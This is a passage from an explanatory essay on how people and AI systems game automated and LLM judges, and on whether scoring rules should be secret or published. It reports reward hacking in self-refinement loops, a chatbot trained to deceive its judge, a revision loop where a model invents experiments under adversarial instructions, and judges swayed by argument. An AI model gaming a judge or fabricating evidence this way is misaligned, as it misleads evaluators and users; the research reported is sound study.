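*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study, although it tested a feedback tool and did not look for gaming. In it, 48 university students revised argumentative essays of about 200 words that initially scored roughly 60 out of 100. Each student revised one essay alone, then two with GPT-4.1, returning for more feedback until satisfied, and then a final one alone. A third of the students saw an overall score and a general comment. Another third saw a rubric with a mark for each criterion. The rest saw the same rubric, but could also click on a mark to see the reasons for it and request edits that would raise it. Students in the other two groups had to ask a chatbot for edits.

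The researchers then measured the gains with two versions of an LLM judge, one with the rubric and one without.

| Feedback | Average gain, judge without the rubric | Average gain, judge with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score and general comment | 16.1 | 16.2 |
| Rubric with marks | 19.2 | 23.8 |
| Rubric with marks, reasons and edits | 26.7 | 30.8 |

Students who never saw the rubric gained the same number of points under both versions of the judge. Those who saw it gained four to five points more under the version that used it. They may have written to satisfy the rubric, or it may have drawn their attention to real faults that the other version did not detect.

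Two writing tutors graded 96 of the 192 revised essays without knowing which feedback the students had received. Agreement between their total scores and the rubric judge's was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. This measure falls if a judge is consistently too generous, so a large judge gap across the whole sample is unlikely. But Bai and colleagues don't report the tutors' scores by group, and the overall figure could hide a gap in one group. The tutors also used the same rubric as the judge, so any fault in it would affect their scores too. The students received a flat fee, which gave them little reason to trick anyone.

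On the final essay, which they revised alone, students improved their scores by more than they had on the first. The increase was 9.7 points for those who had used the full tool and 4.2 for those who had seen only general comments. These scores also came from an LLM judge, so the students may have become better at revising or better at predicting the judge. One student in the general-comment group said that an unchanged score after revisions "made me want to give up", as some of the trainees did with the ETIPS scorer.

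Agreement between judges and people can be far lower on other tasks. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared an LLM judge's scores for participants' work with the average scores of three human raters. The correlation was 0.58 for generating images, 0.17 for an outreach task and 0.16 for inventing acronyms. The correlation for acronyms is probably low partly because people disagree about what makes a good one.

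*Nonslop* (2026) describes a writing game in which players needed at least 10 points out of 15 from GPT-4o mini to reach the next level, and could try again if they failed. The game's designers presented the judge as flawed, in keeping with the game's humour, so a pass did not mean the writing was good.

### Who optimises for LLM judges now?

Developers have the most scope to optimise against a judge, because they often run it themselves and can query it as often as they can afford. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft uses OpenAI's models to assess the relevance of Bing's search results. The paper also describes Valence, which makes an AI workplace coach. Its developers test prompts and settings on simulated conversations, which an LLM judge scores. The judge gave the coach higher ratings for effectiveness than people did, so the company now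 uses separate models for coaching and scoring, and calibrates the scores against human ratings.

Researchers who build chatbots also test them on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares each answer with one from a baseline model. A higher ranking can attract users and citations.

LLM judges have more recently begun to matter to researchers who submit papers. A 2024 study estimated that 7% to 15% of reviews at most of the conferences and journals it examined showed AI use beyond correcting grammar. The AI conference AAAI has since officially tried AI reviews, which authors and reviewers viewed favourably. Researchers who expect a chatbot to read their paper may well ask one to review it before they submit. But like job applicants using a résumé checker, they can practise only on a substitute, because they don't know the real reviewer's model or prompt.

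### Ten rounds with an AI reviewer

Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, automated this kind of revision. They took 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, the main reviewing platform for a group of language-technology conferences. About a third of the papers had been unsuccessful. The loop works as follows:

1. Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, reviews the paper and gives it an overall score from 1 to 5, in half-point steps.
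2. The same model, with a different prompt, picks one type of edit from a list and proposes a change that addresses a weakness in the review.
3. Another copy of the model checks that the edit is of a permitted type and that the passage it replaces is really in the paper. If not, the paper stays as it is for that round.
4. The loop starts again with the edited paper, for ten rounds in total.

The researchers tried three sets of instructions. The constrained version allowed only superficial changes, such as correcting the language, clarifying a point or reorganising the text. The default version listed the same edits but neither forbade nor encouraged deeper changes. In the adversarial version, the goal was acceptance by any means, and the list also included invented evidence, better numbers and descriptions of experiments that never took place. For comparison, the model also scored the unedited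 papers again.

| Instructions | Score fell | No change | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, only rescoring | 28.2% | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| Default | 25.3% | 44.1% | 30.6% |
| Adversarial | 28.5% | 35.9% | 35.6% |
| Constrained | 22.4% | 41.7% | 36.0% |

Under the constrained instructions, 36% of scores rose, a figure highlighted in the paper's abstract. But 27% rose when papers were rescored without any edits, so the edits added only about nine percentage points. They also lowered the share of falling scores by about six percentage points. The average effect was small, at 0.20 standard deviations. It was larger for rejected papers (0.32) than for accepted ones (0.13), perhaps because rejected papers had more faults that an editor could fix. Luck doesn't explain this difference, because rescoring the unedited rejected papers lowered slightly more scores than it raised.

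Allowing the model to cheat helped less than Hatzel and colleagues expected. Under the adversarial instructions, the model almost always described extra experiments and rarely used the other dishonest options. The researchers suggest that the additions may have contradicted the rest of the paper, or that the model's safety training may have limited its cheating. A dishonest human author would not have that training and could check for contradictions.

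The loop is also inefficient because it follows the review's advice without checking whether the score went up, so edits that lower the score stay in the paper. An author who undid such edits might do better, but would have trouble recognising them because scores vary between runs. When the researchers ran the same model and prompt three times on each unedited paper, the scores differed for 79% of papers.

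### Would the gains carry over to other reviewers?

Hatzel and colleagues did not show the edited papers to human reviewers or to another model. Their loop also made the author's task easier by using the same model and prompt for the practice reviews and the final one, whereas a real author would have to guess the final reviewer's model and prompt.

Other results in the paper suggest that the gains would only partly carry over to human reviewers. GPT-5.4 mentioned more of the weaknesses that human reviewers had listed than any other model did, but still only about half, so an author could address every complaint in an LLM review and leave many human objections unanswered. The models also predicted human scores poorly. Averaged across five prompts, the best models missed the mean human score by 0.74 points, while always guessing 2.5 would have missed it by 0.68. However, human reviewers also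 disagreed with each other (their scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.26), so it would take many reviews to detect a small improvement.

The researchers also leave open whether the successful edits count as gaming. Clarifying a sentence or moving a definition earlier can help any reader. If human reviewers also gave the edited papers higher scores, the judge gap might be close to zero.

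The size of the effect may depend heavily on the instructions. Hatzel and colleagues cite a 2026 position paper by Baumann and colleagues, in which a single prompt to improve a manuscript in response to LLM reviews raised scores substantially. The default instructions in *Review Arcade* are based on that prompt but had little effect. The two results are compatible because Hatzel and colleagues had removed the parts of the prompt that might encourage deeper changes.

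Because a model did all the editing, the experiment can't show how people learn what a judge rewards. A human author might notice that every review asks for the same thing, lose interest after three rounds, or go back to the laboratory and run the missing experiment. The experiment does show how much an author could gain without learning anything. The review supplies the direction and the chatbot makes the changes, so the author only has to copy text between the two. Here the gain was modest after ten rounds. Psychologists found that people learn hidden weights slowly and inconsistently, but that would not limit an author who works this way.

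### One model to build a search system and to grade it

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search, disagree about how far an LLM can replace human assessors. Grading a search system requires knowing which documents are relevant to each query. People used to decide this, but an LLM judge can do it much faster and at lower cost, and its rankings of systems often match those based on human grades. Ian Soboroff, who opposes the practice, argues that it makes the judge "a ceiling on performance", since a system gets no credit for finding a relevant document that the judge doesn't recognise as relevant.

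Dietz and colleagues study a different problem, which arises when the judge also becomes part of the system. They took the 60 best systems from a 2024 competition at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, and re-sorted each system's results by relevance grades from an LLM judge called Umbrela. They then scored the re-sorted lists twice, once with Umbrela's grades and once with human ones. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the most relevant documents come near the top.

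| | Original results | Re-sorted results |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems that Umbrela and people put in opposite order | 8% | 18% |
| Agreement between the two rankings (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect) | 0.84 | 0.63 |

Re-sorting the results with the judge improved them according to the human grades, but it also made the judge a bad measure of how good the systems were. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 with Umbrela's grades, which would leave almost nothing to improve. With human grades, the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72.

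The damage was greatest at the top of the ranking, where researchers look for the next advance. Among the 20 best systems, tau fell to 0.44, so Umbrela and the human assessors disagreed about the order of 28% of pairs.

This case is extreme because the re-sorted systems had the judge's exact grade for every document, as if their developers had made unlimited queries to the judge that would decide the result. In a milder example, one of the original entries, which contained an LLM judge, scored 0.81 with Umbrela's grades but only 0.63 with human ones.

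In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz predicts that the problem will spread. Researchers first show that a judge agrees with people about systems that don't use it. Developers then build the judge into their systems because it improves them. As more do so, the original check applies less and less to the systems being graded, and a worse system may win. This remains a forecast, since few of the 2024 entries contained an LLM judge.

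*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language version of the argument, adds that using several judges or varying their prompts won't solve the problem, because developers can build those into their systems too. It says human judgment is different because no one can install it as a component. Developers can train a model to imitate human grades, as Page did with essays in the 1960s, but fresh human grades can reveal where the imitation fails.

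Deliberate deception is a separate risk. Researchers have shown that crafted inputs can make LLM judges accept irrelevant text, and Dietz and colleagues propose an annual contest to find such weaknesses.

### Essays that one model wrote and graded

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that did include human graders. It started with 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. One copy of a model graded an essay against a rubric and suggested improvements. Another copy rewrote the essay, and the two repeated this for five rounds. Three people then graded each version on the same rubric, from 1 to 10, and no one saw two versions of the same essay from the same run.

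With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The human graders agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but their scores for depth, detail and style stopped rising after one round or fell in later ones. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the human scores rose with them in the later rounds.

The researchers also gave each GPT-3.5 essay to a fresh copy of the judge, which saw none of the earlier drafts or comments. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, so most of the inflation depended on the judge having seen the earlier conversation.

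Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds the writer and the judge could see. When both saw the same history, the judge's scores were clearly too high, and more so with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the excess was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that two copies of a model with the same history come to misread the rubric in the same way. With only 23 essays in each condition, though, they could have missed a smaller excess.

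This matters for a student who revises in one long chat and asks for a new mark after each draft. Pan and colleagues' proposed explanation may not apply, because the student isn't a copy of the model. But pasting the latest draft into a new chat takes only one query, and in this experiment a fresh judge was a much better guide to human opinion.

### Training a model to please a judge

A developer can go further and train a model on a judge's scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied how highly a stronger judge rates models trained this way. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. They then trained several chatbots to get high scores from the smaller judges, which rated answers from 0 to 9, and had the reference judge score the chatbots' answers.

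Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. Most chatbots trained against these judges reached the maximum score of 9, but the reference judge eventually rated them lower and lower. Using a larger judge of this kind only delayed the decline.

Other judges had learned from the reference judge's reasoning to write out their own before giving a score. Chatbots trained against these judges got high scores from both the judge used in training and the reference judge. But when the researchers read the answers, they found the same strategy for deceiving the judge in more than 100 answers from one such chatbot, which wasn't doing what users had asked. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to target the strategy did not help.

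The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this small chatbot scored 89.6% on the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. But it scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's section of difficult requests, and chatbots that Liu and colleagues trained from two other base models did not do as well.

People are unlikely to discover such a strategy in the same way. The chatbots' scores from the reference judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps before rising sharply. Each step used at least 1,024 scored answers, so the discovery required at least 700,000 queries. But once someone finds a trick, others can copy it, as candidates for the Pearson Test of English copied templates.

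### Judges that change their minds

People can argue with an LLM judge, which students could not do with e-rater. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 100 pairs of answers to users' requests and asked which answer in each pair was better. Asking again changed 1% of the verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. But when a follow-up message argued for the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of the verdicts changed. The figure was 74% when the message claimed that outside experts disagreed with the judge.

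The answers stayed the same, so a reversal could only correct a mistake or create one. In the 86 pairs with human preferences, the challenges reversed 54% of the verdicts that people disagreed with, but also 45% of those they agreed with. Since people had agreed with 68% of the first verdicts, 64% of the reversals overturned a verdict they had agreed with. Never reopening a verdict would prevent these errors, but it would also prevent the corrections.

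A second test gives reason to be careful with the 49% figure. Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for without regard to the judge's first verdict, and 19.4% of the verdicts changed. The judges chose the recommended answer no more often than after a neutral request. By a rough calculation, a challenge reversed about a fifth of the verdicts whether it opposed the judge's first choice or supported it, which is hard to reconcile with the 49% in the first test. The second test suggests that a challenge can change these judges' verdicts without moving them towards the answer it recommends. If so, a student who disputes a mark may get a different one, but not necessarily a higher one. Both models are old, and newer ones may change their verdicts less readily.

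### Which lessons from older scorers still hold?

Essay scorers' agreement with a trusted grader on ordinary work poorly predicted how well they would resist gaming, and the same is true of LLM judges. One of the small judges that Liu and colleagues trained had an agreement score of 0.88 with the reference judge, where 1 is perfect agreement, but chatbots still learned to exploit it.

A hidden second score may offer less protection than it did on Kaggle. There, gains that came from luck on the public labels didn't carry over to the private ones. But many language models share weaknesses, so a trick that raises the score from one LLM judge can also raise the score from a second. A held-out judge therefore has to make different errors from the visible one, and people are more likely to do that than another LLM is.

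Knowledge of particular tricks has gone out of date. Repeating paragraphs fooled e-rater in 2001 but lowered the scores from Walsh and Ivan's LLM-based grader. Page's argument that only a good writer could master a scoring program is also much weaker now that a chatbot can make the edits.

As with Summary Street, improving the work may often be the easiest way to respond to an LLM judge's early feedback, because a first draft usually has real faults. In the GPT-3.5 essays, the human scores for depth, detail and style stopped improving after the first round or declined later, while the judge's scores kept rising. A writer who stops after a round or two may therefore keep most of the real improvement, while later rounds are more likely to raise only the judge's score.

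## Should a judge's criteria be secret or published?

When a judge's criteria are secret, people have to learn what it rewards from its answers. Its designers could publish the criteria, but many refuse because they expect people to game them. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of FICO, an American credit-scoring company that keeps its exact formula secret, although the public knows roughly what goes into it.

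The case for keeping a judge's criteria secret assumes that people need to know a rule to game it, that secrecy keeps them from learning it, and that the accuracy this protects is worth more than the harm to honest people, who don't know the rule either.

### Can people game a rule they don't know?

People can game a score without knowing its formula when it is obvious what counts, so hiding the formula would not prevent it. Freelancers know that high ratings help them get work, even if they don't know how a platform combines the ratings. Kellogg Insight describes how some freelancers on the platform FindWork offered customers a discount for a high rating, or asked a friendly customer to split one project into several contracts and rate each of them. Others cancelled a job that was going badly, and lost the pay, to avoid a low rating.

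Knowing a judge's rule may not be enough to game it. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that harmful gaming is possible only under narrow conditions. The rule must rely on proxies that are loosely tied to what the decision maker cares about. People must be able to change those proxies, and a better decision must be worth the effort or expense. They must also understand how the rule combines the proxies, since changing one may not change the decision.

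If a short applicant learns that a shelf-stacking job favours tall people, they can't grow taller, but they can point out that short people reach the lower shelves more easily. If an algorithm flags travellers who pay cash for last-minute plane tickets, a drug smuggler could avoid being flagged by booking two weeks ahead by card, but that would leave a data trail and might not suit the smuggler's business.

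Cofone and Strandburg add that not every strategic response does harm. A borrower who learns that late payments lower a credit score, and starts paying on time, becomes a better risk. Even fooling a rule can correct its mistakes, as when a job applicant changes the name on a résumé to avoid racial bias. They also warn that an organisation may use gaming as an excuse to hide bias or careless design.

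Their argument fits loans and parole better than writing. Lenders can get much of their data from third parties, and few people can easily change their income or arrest record. But a writer controls every word of an essay, and a chatbot can change its length, vocabulary and structure together in seconds. A complex rule also gives less protection when people can resubmit, because they can hill climb without understanding the rule.

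Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that gaming an algorithm can do more damage than fooling one person, because the same algorithm makes so many decisions. An interviewer may also notice that everyone has started wearing a suit and stop giving credit for it, while an unmodified algorithm would keep rewarding suits. In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) describe gaming as a continuing series of moves and countermoves. They expect it to increase errors in most cases, according to Cofone and Strandburg. The Kenyan phone experiment gives both sides some support. Publishing the ordinary rule made it less accurate, but by much less than a model of perfect gaming predicted.

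### Does secrecy keep people from finding out?

Rahman (2021), in *The Invisible Cage*, studied a freelancing platform that tried to stop gaming through secrecy. The research took more than three years and combined interviews, archival data and observation as a registered user. Nearly all workers had close to a perfect five-star rating, so the ratings no longer helped tell them apart. The platform therefore introduced a new score and kept its formula secret.

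*Opaque Algorithms Are Creating an Invisible Cage for Platform Workers* (2021), Rahman's summary for the Marxist Sociology Blog, reports that some workers' scores rose and others' fell at the end of a project, even when nothing seemed to have gone wrong. Even the most successful workers couldn't work out the formula. When workers thought they had found a pattern, the algorithm changed or other workers reported something different. One worker compared the score to a grade based on unknown criteria and asked, "how are you supposed to improve?"

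Secrecy kept the rule hidden from these workers, but they got a new score only when a project ended, and each project differed from the last in many ways. A student who can change one paragraph and see a new score a minute later has a much better chance of learning the rule. People can also pool what they know, as when volunteers in Germany donated their data to a project that tried to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score.

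Secrecy also changed how the freelancers behaved. Some experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others used the platform less. Workers who depended on the platform and saw their scores fall tried to persuade clients to deal with them elsewhere, which could get their accounts suspended. Those who depended on it less looked for other sources of work, though no other platform gave them the same access to clients. The platform earned nothing from deals made elsewhere, so secrecy cost it money too.

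*Algorithms and their Affordances* (Bellesia, 2023) cites research suggesting that workers keep some control even when scores are opaque. In one study it cites, workers complied with the algorithm by contacting fewer clients or undervaluing their work, neither of which makes the work better. Rahman's evidence can't show whether the secret scores identified better freelancers than the old ratings did, so the third premise remains open.

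### When secrecy makes decisions less accurate

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, compare the errors of a secret rule with those of the same rule when everyone knows it. They call the difference the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate when the rule is secret − error rate when it is published.

The designer of a robust rule assumes that people will know the rule and game it. When the rule is secret, people instead guess it from examples, such as their friends' applications and the results, and respond to their guess. If the price of opacity is positive, this secrecy makes the decisions worse.

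Suppose applicants' true ability is normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and those at 50 or above are qualified. With coaching, anyone can raise their test score above their true ability, and getting accepted is worth the effort of raising it by up to 20 points. The designer sets the cut-off at 70. If the cut-off is public, everyone at 50 or above gets in, raising their score to 70 if necessary, while nobody below 50 finds it worth the effort. The rule classifies everyone correctly, but for a person at 50, the effort of coaching nearly cancels out the benefit of being accepted.

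Suppose the cut-off is secret and everyone thinks it is 69. Applicants between 49 and 69 raise their scores to 69 and fail. Only people who had already reached 70 get in, and the rule wrongly rejects 48% of all applicants, so the price of opacity is 48 percentage points. If everyone thinks the cut-off is 71, only applicants between 50 and 51 give up. They make up 4% of the total, so the price of opacity is four percentage points.

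Ghalme and colleagues simulated this kind of population, with each person learning the rule from a separate set of examples. Secrecy raised the judge's error rate by about 50 percentage points when people saw only a few examples, and the increase levelled off at about 30 points once they had seen around a hundred. By then their estimates of the rule were very accurate, but small errors still mattered because so many people had moved to just beside the cut-off. Real applicants might aim a little higher to be safe, which would take more effort but prevent many of these failures.

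In this model, secrecy can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse, because anyone who reaches the cut-off by guesswork would also have reached it with full information. Secrecy therefore adds an error for each qualified person it keeps out and removes one for each unqualified person it keeps out. If it keeps out eight qualified and five unqualified people in every hundred, the error rate rises by three percentage points. If it keeps out three qualified and seven unqualified, the error rate falls by four points.

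A second simulation used 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper and six features that a borrower could change, such as the use of available credit. Secrecy reduced accuracy by about nine percentage points when people saw few examples and still by about four when they saw 4,096. The borrowers' responses were hypothetical, and the correct answers came from the site's own risk scores, not from records of who repaid. When people in Nairobi responded to real payments, the robust rule was more accurate when it was secret.

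Secrecy can cause further errors when a rule changes. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, assume that people can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Each past rule has γ times the weight of the one that followed it, where γ is between 0 and 1.

For example, a hiring filter screens one applicant a month, who has time to prepare either a certificate or a portfolio. After years of accepting certificates, the employer finds that portfolios are a better guide and secretly changes the rule. If γ is 0.9, the new rule has a weight of 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, in applicants' estimates after seven months. Until then, applicants expect certificates to work better and bring those, so the filter rejects the first seven even if they are all qualified. If the employer had announced the change, the first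 applicant could have brought a portfolio.

In the worst case, this delay multiplies the designer's mistakes by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Shao and colleagues also find that secrecy can hide people's real features from the designer. In the standard model, people who know the rule don't change their features if no change would get them accepted, so the designer can learn from their real features. People who don't know the rule may change their features anyway. If three kinds of applicant all submit similar portfolios, the designer can't tell which kind the filter has wrongly rejected. The number of mistakes can then grow in proportion to the number of starting points that lead to the same final appearance.

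These results describe the worst possible sequence of applicants, not a typical one, and assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly if people knew it. But the delay matters for any defence that relies on changing a secret rule, including the misleading rank changes Google patented, because honest people also can no longer tell what works.

### Publishing part of the rule

Designers can also publish only part of a rule. Cohen and colleagues study a designer who tells people something true but incomplete, such as a range that contains the cut-off. People start with shared beliefs about the rule, narrow them using the announcement, and then decide whether raising their score is worth the effort.

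To see how this could help, take the same applicants, but with a cut-off of 65. At first, they think every cut-off between 50 and 90 is equally likely. The percentages in the table are shares of all applicants.

| What the designer announces | Who raises their score | Unqualified people accepted | Qualified people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | 0% | 43% |
| "Between 55 and 70" | Those from 50 to 70 | 0% | 0% |
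| "Exactly 65" | Those from 45 to 65 | 19% | 0% |

Without an announcement, each extra point raises the chance of acceptance by only 1 in 40, which is worth half the effort it takes, so nobody tries to improve. The announced range is narrower, so each extra point within it raises the chance by 1 in 15, and anyone who makes the effort will go all the way to 70. This is worthwhile for people who start at 50 or above, but not for those who start lower. As a result, the qualified people are accepted and the others are not.

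The designer could get the same result by publishing a cut-off of 70, so in this example vagueness helps only if the cut-off is fixed. The designer must also know what applicants believe. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, accuracy rises from 55% under full disclosure to 100% because applicants still think the cut-off is probably lower than it is. An organisation that relied on such a mistake would have trouble justifying this to the people it rejected.

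Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for decisions based on a single score. Whatever exactly people believe, full disclosure never leads to more rejections of qualified people than a partial announcement does. They also prove that announcing nothing never leads to more acceptances of unqualified people than full disclosure does. A college that mainly wants to avoid missing good students therefore has more reason to publish its cut-off than an agency that licenses pilots.

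Real judges have more to disclose than a cut-off. The next table uses an essay judge as an example.

| What the designer publishes | Example | What people can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | "We measure how well students argue" | Question whether it is the right goal |
| Rubric or list of features | "Thesis, evidence, organisation, grammar" | Work on these, or look for blind spots in them |
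| Weights | "Length counts for 32%" | Calculate which change pays most |
| Individual reasons | "Your second claim has no evidence" | Add evidence, or something that looks like it |

There is a strong case for publishing the construct, meaning what a judge is meant to measure, because knowing it hardly helps people game the score. Cofone and Strandburg make a similar point about a hypothetical parole algorithm that predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested again. Knowing that it predicts arrests doesn't by itself help prisoners change their scores, but it lets them and the public object that an arrest is a poor substitute for a violent crime, which is what the parole board cares about.

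They also think organisations can often publish the features without the weights, as banks and credit bureaus do. This is safer when people get few answers. A student who knows the features of a simple essay scorer and gets exact scores can soon work out the weights, but a job applicant who gets one rejection would learn much less from a similar list.

The danger of publishing a judge's weights depends on which proxies it uses. A large weight on length encourages people to pad their writing, while a large weight on paying debts on time encourages them to pay on time. The nearest equivalent to the weights for an LLM judge is the full prompt and the name of the model. Publishing both reveals much more than publishing a rubric, because people no longer have to guess the prompt when they practise on a private copy.

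People learn less about the whole rule from the reasons for an individual decision, but more about what to do next. These reasons can also expose errors in the data. An applicant who learns that the software missed the degree on their résumé can correct the record, which makes the decision more accurate.

### Who learns a secret rule?

Keeping the criteria secret leaves some people better informed than others. Some can pay for practice scores, hire a coach who has seen a demonstration of the software, ask a friend who works for the company or, like Lazare Simmons, get help from a parent.

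Ghalme and colleagues used the real social network on Prosper to show how a secret lending rule could affect borrowers. They assumed that people could see the features and results of their contacts and their contacts' contacts. One well-connected borrower knew people the rule had approved and others it had rejected, correctly inferred that no change was necessary, and got the loan. Another would also have qualified without changes, but all except one of this person's contacts had been rejected, so the borrower drew the wrong conclusion, changed several features and got rejected. A third could have qualified with reasonable effort but had few contacts, overestimated the effort needed and did nothing.

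In the same simulation, people who saw few examples did worst. Among good borrowers whom a published rule would have accepted, the secret rule rejected about half of those with the least information. The harm from secrecy can therefore fall mainly on honest people who don't know anyone with a loan. In a related 2022 study cited by Cohen and colleagues, people learned a secret scoring rule from others like themselves, and unequal access to examples led to unfair results between groups.

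Publishing the rule gives everyone the same information, but, as in Kenya, some people are better able to use it. Coaching schools would probably study published weights more closely than most students would. Publication therefore reduces the advantage of inside knowledge, but the advantages of money and free time remain. If the rule rewards something expensive to fake, it may even favour the rich more openly than before.

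### What the law requires organisations to explain

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises the leading case. A customer could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check, and asked the company that ran the check how it worked.

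The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied clearly enough for the customer to understand which personal data it used and how. The company doesn't have to hand over the algorithm itself. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that considers the information a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or court, which balances the interests of both sides.

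The EU's newer AI Act also regulates automated decisions, but EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay its implementation, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

On May 14, 2026, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a narrower one. The new law covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, in areas including jobs, education and lending. Particle News' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* reports that organisations must tell people before they use such technology and give a plain-language explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision. People can also ask for corrections and human review.

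These duties are not yet in force as of early December 2026. According to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, if the attorney general completes the necessary rules by then. A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Skadden quotes the definition of an adverse outcome, which includes a decision that materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or service. That probably covers losing a university place but not a low mark on one homework essay.

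The two laws could treat the same job applicant differently. The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an employer might argue that it doesn't cover cases where software ranks 1,000 résumés and a recruiter chooses from the top ten. Colorado's law requires only that the software materially influenced the decision, which is easier to show for an applicant whose résumé nobody read.

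Both laws focus on explaining decisions to the people affected, and neither requires the explanation to include the weights. A single explanation may therefore be little help in gaming the judge. But a coach who collected explanations from 50 clients rejected by the same employer could learn much more about the rule than any one of them alone.

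## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

An organisation that has to explain its decisions can't rely on secrecy to stop gaming. It needs to know how easily people could game its judge, preferably before using it to decide anyone's result. In *Managing What We Can Measure*, Higgins and Heilman (2014) proposed a way to estimate this risk before launch and tried it on open-source engines that score short answers.

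### Testing known tricks

Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines to Gaming*, describe the method in a patent for ETS:

1. Score a set of real answers.
2. Alter every answer in the same way, for example by repeating its text or adding words from the question.
3. Score the altered answers.
4. Calculate the lift:

lift = average score of the altered answers − average score of the originals.

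One study tested three scoring engines on ten questions by repeating answers up to two more times, adding up to 30 words from the question and adding up to 30 academic words, alone and in combination. Repeating an answer twice more raised one engine's scores by an average of only 0.18 points, but on four of the ten questions the best combination of tricks raised them by more than a point. Testing each trick separately can therefore make an engine look safer than it is. The gain from the best of 53 combinations will also be partly due to chance, so that combination needs a second test on fresh answers.

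The lift equals the judge gap only if the alteration doesn't change the quality of the work. If repeating an essay raises the engine's score by 0.18 points but would lower human readers' scores by a full point, the gap is 1.18 points. A trick with no lift can also reveal a flaw in the engine, as when McGee reversed the facts in a history essay and the score stayed the same.

A lift test takes few resources, and it doesn't burden honest users because it uses old answers. But it covers only the tricks that the testers think of, and it can't show how quickly people would find those tricks.

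### Plotting the judge gap against queries

An organisation can measure that by letting people query the judge and tracking how the gap grows. Suppose it randomly assigns 500 students to five groups with different query budgets and pays them for a high score from the judge. Everyone revises one essay for the same length of time. The judge then rescores the first and last drafts, which removes lucky scores, and a panel grades both without knowing which is which. The numbers in this table are invented.

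| Queries allowed | Rise in judge's score | Rise in panel's score | Judge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Here, feedback improves students' work for about five queries, and after that only the judge's score rises. A limit of five queries would keep all of the improvement and a third of the gap between the judge's score and the work's real quality. If the gap varies between students with a standard deviation of one point, the average for a group of 100 has a standard error of 0.1, so the gap after five queries is probably real, but the gap after one could be chance. Random assignment matters because students who choose to submit 50 drafts may differ from those who stop at five.

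In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small language model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and another copy of the model judge them. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the pass rate on hidden tests. When the judge chose one program from all 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

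In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed a model during training on medical questions. Every 20 steps, they compared the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge that was not used in training. Both rose at first, but after about 240 steps the stronger judge's scores began to fall while the training judge's kept rising. A stronger judge can be wrong too, but if it were only harsher by a fixed amount, its scores would have kept rising as well.

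### Giving people less feedback

A query budget is the simplest defence, and the curve above shows how to set one. It works best when each person has one account and can't easily learn from others. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards and the PTE candidates who compared results online got around this limit.

A budget also takes feedback away from people who would use it well. *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts* (2025), a study of programming students at five community colleges, found that those who checked the feedback between two submissions were more likely to improve their score. Diligent students may check more often, so the feedback may not have caused all the improvement.

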